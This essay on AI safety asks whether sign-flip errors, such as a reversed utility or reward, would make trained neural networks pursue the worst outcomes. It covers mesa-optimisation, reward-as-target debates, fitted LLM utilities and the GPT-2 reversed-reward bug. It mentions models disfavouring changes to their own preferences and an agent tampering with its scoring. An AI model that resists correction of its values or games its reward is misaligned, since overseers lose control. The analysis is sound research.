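# Whether sign-flip failures carry over from explicit utility functions to trained neural networks

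## The original argument about a reversed utility function

In AI safety, a sign flip is an error or attack that replaces a quantity with its negative, so that a system lowers what its designers meant it to raise. In the classic version of the worry, the quantity is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Suppose engineers build a very capable AI that tries to maximize this number, and the rule captures human values well. A stray minus sign would then make the AI pursue the outcomes that people most want to avoid, some of which are arguably worse than extinction.

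Writers on AI risk developed this argument in the 2010s, mostly imagining an AI whose goal is written into its program as an explicit formula. Developers of current chatbots instead train large neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes a utility function into the code. Whether the concern still applies depends on the original argument's assumptions.

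### Utility functions and their negatives

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard definition: the expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely the act is to produce it. In symbols:

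EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o. P(o given A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the act with the highest EU.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If every utility is negated, the expected utilities become −5 and −4, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home and would prefer rain.

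Reversing the sign of U doesn't change the probabilities, so the walker judges the weather as well as before. The minus sign factors out of the sum, so the act with the highest expected −U is the one with the lowest expected U. The formula represents what an agent knows with probabilities and what it wants with utilities. Much of the sign-flip argument depends on this separation, which lets an engineer or an accident change one without changing the other.

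An agent's choices stay the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but multiplying every utility by −1 reverses all of the agent's preferences.

The effect of reversing a utility function depends on the goal. In the table below, V accurately represents human values and P counts paperclips, the traditional example of a goal unrelated to anything people care about. The numbers are invented, and each agent can bring about whichever future it prefers.

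| Future | V | −V | P (trillions of paperclips) | −P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. People flourish on many worlds | 100 | −100 | 3 | −3 |
| B. Life goes on about as now | 10 | −10 | 2 | −2 |
| C. Everyone is dead and nothing of ours remains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Everyone is dead and all matter is paperclips | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| E. Vast numbers of people live in torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | −1 |
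| The agent's choice | A | E | D | C |

Negating the paperclip count makes the agent pick C, a world with no paperclips. That is a catastrophe, but for us it is about as bad as what the unflipped agent would have done. The agent has no reason to cause torment, and it has very little to minimise, since almost every future contains hardly any paperclips.

When V is negated, however, the agent picks E because E has the lowest V of anything on the list. With a longer list, it will find something worse. Making V more accurate now does harm, because each true detail that the designers add about what people cannot bear helps the −V agent find worse outcomes.

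Row E needs some defence, since one might doubt that any future is worse than no future. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, begin with individuals, citing a survey in which most of the severely ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave their bed as worse than death. They concede that the patients made these judgements in advance, but people in several countries have also chosen voluntary euthanasia over living on in such conditions. By analogy, Sotala and Gloor add a "hellish" level of severity above the "terminal" one, for civilisations as well as for persons, and argue that suffering on that scale should be avoided under nearly all plausible value systems. The analogy is loose, but the sign-flip argument only requires that V rank some future below extinction, and for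 most people's values it surely does.

### Why V lies close to −V

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last revised in December 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a design principle. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for any outcome worse than a quick death for everyone followed by a universe of paperclips. He argues that designers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI at least as broadly competent as a human mind) should keep their design far from any design that would cause such an outcome. An AGI that contained the exact function V would break this rule, because an AGI that optimises V is close in design to one that optimises −V.

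Two designs are "near" each other if a short, simple change turns one into the other. The V agent and the −V agent are near in this sense, although their effects on the world would be almost as different as possible. They can have the same model of the world, the same planning ability and the same stored description of human values, and differ in only one symbol. Computers commonly store a number's sign in a single bit, so a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip could in principle make the change. Yudkowsky calls this kind of event a "simple negative miracle". The V agent is further from a paperclip maximiser, because someone would have to replace V with a different goal.

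Yudkowsky says that closeness to a bad design is not alarming in itself. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and we deal with this by building calculators carefully. He also grants that any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that destroys it, and thinks careful engineering is plausibly the best anyone can do about that. He treats fates worse than death differently for two reasons. They are so bad that even tiny probabilities count. They are also a small target, because most simple goals would merely kill us. A designer can therefore stay away from the whole region, whereas nobody can build a powerful AI that stays well away from ordinary extinction.

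Yudkowsky considers a simple fix: giving the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W treats some meaningless event as the worst possible outcome. The event could be the existence of a sheet of paper bearing one particular string of characters. A flipped AI would then fill the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. He rejects this fix because nobody would have a reason to make such sheets unless W singled them out, so an unflipped AI that could redesign itself would delete W as the surest way to prevent them. He also sketches a version in which W gives a small weight to an event that would happen now and then anyway.

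His deeper remedy is to give an early AGI only limited tasks and to leave out any complete description of human values, above all any description of what people dread more than death. If the sign of its goal were then flipped, the result would be no worse than a paperclip maximizer's. He thinks this also rules out having an early AGI learn human values in general, because information that is enough to identify V is also enough to identify its minimum.

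The cosmic ray is the least plausible part of the story, because error-correcting memory would deal with it, as Brian Tomasik notes in an essay on near misses on his website Reducing Suffering. He worries somewhat more about human error, recalling college physics problems in which he got everything right except a minus sign. Sanity checks and independent teams would catch many such slips, but not all. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign looked at an email that hackers had sent to its chairman, John Podesta, and replied that it was "legitimate"; he later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply would have protected the account and gibberish would have done no harm, but a reply that was two letters short of correct helped the attackers get in.

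### Near-misses

In this literature, a near-miss is an AI whose goals are almost the intended ones, but with an error that makes the outcome worse than if its goals had nothing to do with human values. This is almost the opposite of the term's meaning in aviation, where a near miss is an accident that did not happen.

Tomasik gives two toy examples. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it produces enormous numbers of minds with disorders such as depression and schizophrenia. SignFlip is the V and −V case. MisconfiguredMinds would be terrible, but the suffering in it is a by-product, and Tomasik expects far less of it for a given amount of resources than in SignFlip, where the AI aims to produce suffering and gets better at it the more cleverly it searches. The sign flip is therefore the extreme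 case of a near-miss, because about the smallest possible error leads to the worst result the AI can produce.

The argument implies that alignment work, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, can increase near-miss risk. The risk is roughly zero with no alignment work, because nobody has pointed the AI anywhere near human values, and it is zero with perfect alignment. In between, it rises and then falls, and Tomasik does not claim to know whether more alignment work would now raise or lower it.

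Tomasik also supposes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that someone could create if they tried. An AI that opposes suffering could then remove at most that one millionth, while a flipped one would create the full amount. If the probability of a flip is above one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and declines to draw the conclusion. I think most readers would say he is right, since the default figure is a guess. He is also unsure whether near-misses are worse overall than plain failures, because a paperclip maximiser might simulate minds in agony whenever that helped it to plan, and nothing in its goals would stop it.

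Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, extends the point from formulas to training. Most goals that an AI could end up with are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce an AI that seeks it. A training process that almost succeeds is more likely to produce one, because it has made the AI's decisions depend on suffering. DiGiovanni's real, low-stakes example is a bug at OpenAI that trained a version of the language model GPT-2 towards the text people had rated worst.

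### The five premises

For a sign flip to end in something like row E, five things have to be true together:

1. One quantity drives the system. In the thought experiment this is the utility function, and everything the agent does follows from it.
2. A small change reverses that quantity and leaves the system's competence intact. A flip that also wrecked the agent's knowledge or planning would give us a broken machine.
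3. The quantity is accurate, including about what is worse than death. If its scale stops at "everyone is dead", a reversed agent has no reason to prefer torment to an empty planet.
4. The system optimises hard enough to approach the minimum. A feeble agent with the goal −V would be unpleasant to have around, but it would get nowhere near the bottom of the scale.
5. Nobody notices and stops it in time.

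An AI with an explicit utility function satisfies the first premise by construction and very nearly satisfies the second. The other three are extra assumptions even for such an AI, and the error itself must also occur. If each of these six conditions had a probability of one in ten, given the ones before it, their combined probability would be one in a million, which is the break-even point in Tomasik's calculation. Both sets of numbers are made up, but they show why "each step is unlikely" does not settle the question, and why it matters so much whether one of the probabilities is close to zero.

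### How developers train current systems

A large language model begins as a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, developers have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text. A number called the loss is high when the network gave little probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, styles of writing and a good deal about what people love and dread, because all of this helps it predict text. The probabilities it now gives to different outputs are its pretraining prior.

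Fine-tuning on examples continues the pretraining procedure with far less text, chosen more carefully. Developers might collect thousands of requests, each with a good answer, and train the model to give those answers a high probability. The method doesn't require the answers to be good. Most of what the model knows still comes from pretraining. The examples mainly change which continuations it is likely to produce, so it now tends to answer a question, where before it might have produced a list of further questions.

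Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model writes an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Since people cannot score millions of outputs by hand, developers show them pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's score then serves as the training reward. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with, because without one the model tends to drift into strange, poor text that scores well. The reward model is the part of this process that looks most like an explicit utility function, because it gives each output a number and a typo can reverse the sign. But it scores text rather than states of the world, developers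 normally leave it out of the finished product, and a model that received high rewards in training does not necessarily pursue them.

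## What could count as the objective of a trained network

People call several different things the objective of a trained language model, and a minus sign would do something different to each of them.

| Candidate | Where it is | After training ends | Effect of negating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | A formula in the training code | Absent from the running model | In pretraining, real text becomes improbable and the model writes gibberish |
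| Training reward | Scores that code, people or a reward model attach to outputs | Absent, unless training resumes | Training produces a different model, one that leans towards low-scoring outputs |
| Reward model | The weights of a second network | A file on the developer's disk | Any later training or selection that uses it runs backwards |
| Learned goal | Somewhere in the model's own weights, if anywhere | Present whenever the model runs | The model steers away from what it used to steer towards |
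| Fitted utility function | A researcher's list of numbers | Present for as long as the researcher keeps it | The list changes and the model doesn't |
| Stated values | What the model writes about itself, and the instructions its developers give it | Present | The model describes itself differently, and may act differently |

Formally, the training loss is the best candidate for a trained network's objective, because gradient descent lowers it. But a released chatbot never computes the loss, since it doesn't need to rate an answer to produce one. The same is true of the training reward, so reversing the reward's sign after release would change nothing until someone trained the model again.

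Some developers keep using the reward model after training. They have a chatbot draft, say, sixteen answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. A flipped sign would then take effect immediately, but the damage would be limited, because the user would get the worst of sixteen fairly ordinary answers.

All this assumes that learning stops. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning while they act. An AI that learned continually would need its reward signal throughout its working life, and a sign error in that signal could affect it at any time.

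Of the six candidates, only a learned goal could drive an ordinary chatbot the way V drives the agent in the thought experiment. The first of the five premises therefore depends on whether networks have learned goals.

### A test for separability

Even a network with a learned goal would satisfy the second premise only if the goal is separable, meaning that someone can change what the system pursues without changing its knowledge or skill. One can test this by changing the suspected part, then checking whether the system still knows as much as before and whether it gets about as far towards the new goal as it used to get towards the old one, including in situations it never trained on. If its knowledge is intact but it achieves nothing, it has lost its old goal without acquiring the opposite one.

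A traditional chess program very nearly passes this test. Its evaluation function gives each position a number, which is higher when the position is better for the program, and its search looks many moves ahead for the line that leads to the highest number. If somebody negates the evaluation, the search runs exactly as before, but the program plays to lose. However, the program also uses this number to predict its opponent, who it predicts will always choose the move with the lowest number. Even in this very simple case, negating the evaluation therefore changes a prediction as well as the goal, because the program now predicts that its opponent will play to lose too. Against a normal player, it will be checkmated much sooner than it calculated.

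### What behaviour can't reveal

Anyone can read a chess program's source code, but most of the evidence about a neural network is its behaviour, which can't settle whether the network has an internal goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do.

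They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. R assigns a number to every action in every situation. p turns R into behavior, and it includes all the agent's cleverness and biases. The agent's policy, π, is what it does in each situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to guess the pair.

Take an agent that always picks tea over coffee. At least three accounts fit:

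| Account | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice | Choice after negating the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | Pick the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Contrarian | Pick the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | Pick tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Tea | Tea |

No amount of watching the agent drink tea will distinguish these accounts. The contrarian has the tea lover's planner and reward, both negated. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the same policy. So for every account in which an agent wants something, another account fits the same behavior, in which the agent wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. Only the last column of the table, where someone negates the reward, separates the creature of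 habit from the others. It has no reward to negate, so it goes on picking tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Two minus signs add next to nothing to a program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). The habit account is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond π itself, and every compatible pair has to contain enough information to produce π. They argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human being, which includes real values and real biases, is more complicated than either. An observer needs "normative assumptions" to reach that account. These are beliefs about what agents tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and observation alone can't supply them.

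The theorem applies to observers who see only behavior. Researchers can also inspect and modify a network's internals, so the theorem leaves open whether networks contain anything whose sign could be flipped. But it does mean that a chatbot's helpfulness, however consistent, doesn't establish that it has a goal of being helpful that a flipped bit could reverse.

A habit of picking tea also lacks the ranking that a flipped agent would need to find the worst drink. If the only other drink is coffee, the agent can pick that, but if there are ninety-nine others, the habit doesn't determine which of them is worst.

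### Networks that might search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless makes a serious argument that training could put a goal inside a network. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

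Gradient descent is an optimiser, but what it produces is usually more like the bottle cap, as with networks that classify images. On some tasks, though, a network that plans would do better than one that relies on rules of thumb, so training might produce one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that the programmers train on the base objective, and the criterion that the network's own search uses the mesa-objective, after a Greek word for "below". The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to score well in training, not one that somebody wrote. Once training is over, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective.

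The objective a network learns can differ from the one its training rewards without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may then navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

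This matters for sign flips because negating a learned goal gives the opposite of what the network learned, which may not be the opposite of what its designers wanted. A reversed red-seeker would avoid red objects, so whether it reached the door would depend on the door's color. Negating the learned goal can produce the −V agent only if the network has first learned V.

An optimiser in this sense nearly passes the separability test by definition, since it has an explicitly represented objective and a search that uses it. The definition is therefore demanding, and in 2019 there was little evidence that ordinary training would produce a network that meets it. The main example of Hubinger and colleagues is TreeQN, a game-playing agent that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures because its engineers built the tree in. They point out that a more general network could in principle learn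 the same procedure, and cite experiments in which networks with memory learned optimisation algorithms. They also call the conditions under which this happens very poorly understood, and leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

Reinforcement learning can seem to make all this unnecessary. It trains a system to get reward, so presumably the system ends up wanting reward, and reward has a sign. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misunderstands what reward does. In the simplest of the methods he has in mind, the update after each action is:

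change in weights = step size × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

Reward here is a multiplier on a change to the network. The network needn't receive it as an input, and the procedure doesn't store it. Turner proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, which might be a rule about rubbish, such as "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, run this grabbing routine". A press could also strengthen thoughts about the button, but only if the robot was already having them when it tidied up, and Turner sees no more reason to expect those than thoughts about the colour of the wall.

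Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without selecting for agents that want it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that optimise for it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as clean floors when the reward is for cleaning.

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, records that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed the argument for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also said that he hadn't analysed what happens when the learner is a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a good deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning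 begins, so it could well already have thoughts about reward that further training would strengthen.

If Turner is wrong and a model does come to pursue its reward score above all, a sign flip in that goal would produce a model that pursues a low score. The surest way to get a low score is probably to tamper with the scoring. Such a model would be closer to the reversed paperclip maximiser than to −V.

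Turner and Quintin Pope developed the constructive part of this view into shard theory. On their account, an agent's values are a loose collection of "shards", each a set of dispositions that past reward built up and particular situations activate. Someone might have one shard that responds to friends in trouble and another to the smell of pizza, with no single quantity governing both.

It is hard to say what negating such an agent would mean. The opposite of the rubbish rule might be to leave rubbish alone, to grab things that aren't rubbish, or to take rubbish out of bins. The rule mixes perception, skill and motive, and no sign change would reverse the motive alone. Reversing one shard would presumably produce an agent that behaves oddly around rubbish but is otherwise the same. An error would have to reverse a great many shards in a coordinated way to produce anything like −V.

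The weakness in this account is that shards may not remain a loose collection. Turner himself expects an intelligent agent that cares about tidiness to refuse to press its own reward button, because it can foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. An agent that protects its values across situations and trades them off consistently starts to resemble one with a utility function.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

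Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for this kind of consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

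They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering, and the predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks x about 84% of the time. Negating every μ turns the 84% into 16%, which makes the formula wrong and leaves the model as it was.

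Hubinger and colleagues note that one can attribute an objective to anything, even a bottle cap, which maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The fitted utilities are more informative than that, because they use only two numbers per outcome, while 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. They also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and did so better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random.

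Other results also support this. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to its expected utility than smaller models did. Linear readouts of the models' internal activity could predict the utilities, though a readout can find information that the model never uses to make decisions. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

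Mazeika and colleagues also included outcomes in which one of the model's own preferences would later reverse. Larger models preferred these outcomes less, especially when the preference to be reversed was strong. So at least the models' stated preferences include one against a sign flip, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

Critics doubt that such answers amount to values. *Do LLMs have desires*, another LessWrong essay, objects that people show what they value by working for it, and that a choice between A and B gives a model no chance to do so. The essay proposes telling models that doing well on a task will bring about an outcome, then checking whether they do better when they prefer that outcome. This test would be much more relevant to sign flips, which are dangerous only in a system that acts on its preferences.

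The most widely discussed finding also depends on the method. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika reported that such ratios move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. A participant in that discussion concluded that the effect disappears with reasoning models, which is a stronger claim than Mazeika's. Still, if a few hundred words of reasoning can shift the utilities that much, the answers given without reasoning did not come from a fixed set of values.

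When the models had no firm preference between two outcomes, they tended to favour one letter. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, leaned strongly towards "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option, since the utilities fit better after averaging over both orders. That is plausible, but averaging would also improve the fit if the bias were meaningless. Their stronger defence is that GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar utilities when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or placed them inside long software logs.

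Another experiment in the same study is harder to reconcile with the idea that each network has one utility function. The researchers told a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Since the weights were the same throughout, a fitted utility function seems to describe the character that a model is portraying, which a line of instruction can change. Even the lowest correlation, 0.13, was far from the −1 of a true reversal.

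The study also comes close to testing separability. The researchers simulated panels of American citizens, collected their preferences, and fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 10,196 questions to answer as the panels did. On questions it hadn't trained on, its agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training also penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to protect its other abilities. The model's rate of choosing its highest-utility option in open questions fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%.

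So someone can change a model's expressed preferences considerably while preserving most of the rest. But the model already agreed with the panels on nearly three questions in four, and a reversal would require a much larger change. The researchers also retrained across the network, with a safeguard to keep everything else the same, rather than finding and altering one component. And the fitted utilities predicted only 30 to 37% of this model's open choices. This is suggestive evidence for the first premise at best, because large models express surprisingly orderly preferences when asked, but it remains unclear how far those preferences drive their behavior.

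### Systems that keep their values apart

The premise is much more likely to hold for systems that plan with an explicit value. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero has a network that estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and a search uses those estimates before every move. Although the network is trained, its engineers know exactly which output is the value and could negate it with one line of code.

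Flipping the sign of a learned value has a different effect from flipping the sign of a reward. Reward measures how good something is now. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it acts well. Suppose an agent can go to a workshop, where it can build something worth 10 or something worth −10, or to an empty field, where it gets −1 whatever it does. The workshop has a value of 10 and the field has a value of −1.

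If the reward flips and the agent recomputes its values, it goes to the workshop and builds the thing worth −10 under the original reward. If the stored values flip instead, the workshop counts as −10 and the field as 1, so the agent goes to the field. It now avoids every place from which it could have achieved a lot, and those are also the places from which it could have done the most harm. The distinction hardly matters in chess, because an agent trying to lose wants positions from which even good play loses. In an open world, the first kind of flip could lead to a catastrophe, while the second could just make the machine useless.

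The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that a future AGI may, like the brain, keep its reward function separate from what it learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two subsystems. The learning subsystem acquires knowledge during life, much as an artificial network does, and the mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets goals and sends reward signals. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the trained parts in the cortex and elsewhere. An AGI built this way would have a reward function in its code for as long as it ran, and a programmer could get the sign of that function wrong.

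In remarks he offered as brainstorming, Byrnes says he thinks such a machine probably wouldn't become capable at all if its steering signals had the wrong sign from the beginning, because steering guides learning as well as motivation. A human baby's brain, for example, seems to come with a simple speech detector that prompts the cortex to attend to voices rather than, say, the details of birdsong. Without that kind of help, a machine might never learn enough to be dangerous. If it did learn, it would probably misbehave in obvious ways while it was still ignorant.

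Byrnes expects that a capable machine would become remarkably ineffective if the sign flipped inside its learning subsystem. He thinks the brain marks means and ends as desirable in the same way, so a flip would make the machine averse to understanding things or having clever ideas, as well as to its former goals.

The more worrying case is a capable machine whose steering signals start to arrive with the wrong sign. At first it would keep most of its old values, because each signal would rewrite only a few of them. Byrnes compares it to someone who has always loved beer and suddenly finds it disgusting, who would stop drinking it but would also wonder what was going on. During this period the machine would have some reason to defend its old goals, and it might shut itself down or email its programmers. Given enough time, though, the signals would replace those goals, since their purpose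 is to change the machine's motives. Byrnes would therefore design the machine to stop and alert a programmer whenever its motives came into serious conflict.

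## The GPT-2 sign error and the mathematics of a reversed reward

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model on a reversed reward. DiGiovanni cites this GPT-2 bug, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes it in one short paragraph. The paper also gives the formula for the reward, so we can work out what a minus sign does in each part of it.

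### What happened

The researchers tested whether a language model could learn a style of writing from human judgements. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, small by current standards, and fine-tuned it on a collection of novels. In the sentiment task, the model had to continue an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens for 24 more in a positive and happy way. Labellers from Scale AI read four continuations of each excerpt and chose the best. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used two million continuations to train GPT-2 to score highly on it.

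When this worked, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued it with "Hello, can I help you?" In one of the trained model's continuations, the constable smiles and waves them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

Labellers had written instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned to score explicit text near the bottom of its scale, probably well below text that was merely sad.

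Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the excerpt. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same account and suggests the same remedy. The remedy is a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, and it would have let any labeller stop the training. This remedy suggests that labellers were reading the model's output while it got worse, although neither text states this. In some of these experiments, the researchers kept collecting judgements during training and retrained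 the reward model on them. If the faulty run worked that way, each time a labeller rejected an explicit passage, the reward model got better at recognising such passages, which made the reversed training better at producing them.

The harm was small because the reward model had seen only short pieces of fiction, and "maximally bad" meant the text it would rate worst. But most of the classical sign-flip story did happen. Training optimized a single number, a coding error reversed its sign, the model could still write, and nobody stopped the training in time.

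### The best response to a penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the reward model's score alone. They used a modified reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Here y is a continuation of some fixed excerpt and r(y) is its score. The model in training assigns y the probability π(y), and the starting model, which is the pretraining prior, assigned it ρ(y). The logarithm is positive if the model has become more likely to write y than at the start. Its average over the model's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and β is the number of points of score subtracted per nat.

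The penalty was meant to keep the model's text close to what the starting model writes, because the reward model had learned from similar text and its scores meant little for very different text. The researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style.

A short derivation gives the π with the highest average R. Writing E for an average over the model's outputs:

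E[R] = E[ r − β log(π/ρ) ] = −β E[ log( π / (ρ·exp(r/β)) ) ]

The product ρ·exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it needn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all possible outputs, and let π* = ρ·exp(r/β) / Z. Then

E[R] = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is at least zero, with equality only when the two distributions are the same. So the best π is π*, whose probabilities are proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full proof of this standard result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

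*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a way of updating beliefs, where the starting model ρ is the prior and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output. Since exp(−r/β) is 1 divided by exp(r/β), reversing the sign of r turns evidence for an output into equally strong evidence against it, and vice versa. With β = 1, an output that scores 2 has its weight multiplied by about 7.4 under the intended reward and divided by about 7.4 under the reversed one.

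The formula separates knowledge from preference, as expected utility theory does. The term ρ represents what the model knows about writing, r represents what training favours, and a minus sign in front of r doesn't change ρ. The training objective is therefore separable, at least on paper, though the trained network may not be.

### Three places for the minus sign

An error could negate the score, the penalty or the whole of R.

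| What the error negates | What training then raises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text that labellers dislike |
| The whole of R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Nonsense, with low scores preferred |
| Only the penalty | r + β log(π/ρ) | Nonsense, with high scores preferred |

If only the score is negative, the derivation above goes through with −r in place of r, and the optimum is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β).

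The other two errors turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the starting model. Because the KL divergence is a convex function of π, the model maximizes the objective by putting all its probability on a single string. The bonus for choosing string y is −β log ρ(y), which is largest for the strings that are least likely under the starting model.

The starting model gives almost all strings a very low probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random string of 24 tokens has, on average, a log probability of −260 or lower under that model. With β = 0.1, which the researchers used in one of their summarisation tasks, a model that always wrote one such string would typically receive a bonus of at least 26 points. They had rescaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's text, so the scores would be small compared with the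 bonus.

Another part of their setup would have made a reversed penalty worse. In the sentiment runs, they adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence near 10 nats, raising it by up to 2% per adjustment when the divergence was too high. If the penalty has the wrong sign, raising β increases the divergence, which raises β again. At the full 2%, β doubles every 35 adjustments. Lambert's course slides link to OpenAI's original code for this controller and to later training libraries.

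Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the labellers. The model responded to quite different excerpts with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. A reversed penalty should produce something at least as strange, since it rewards unlikely text.

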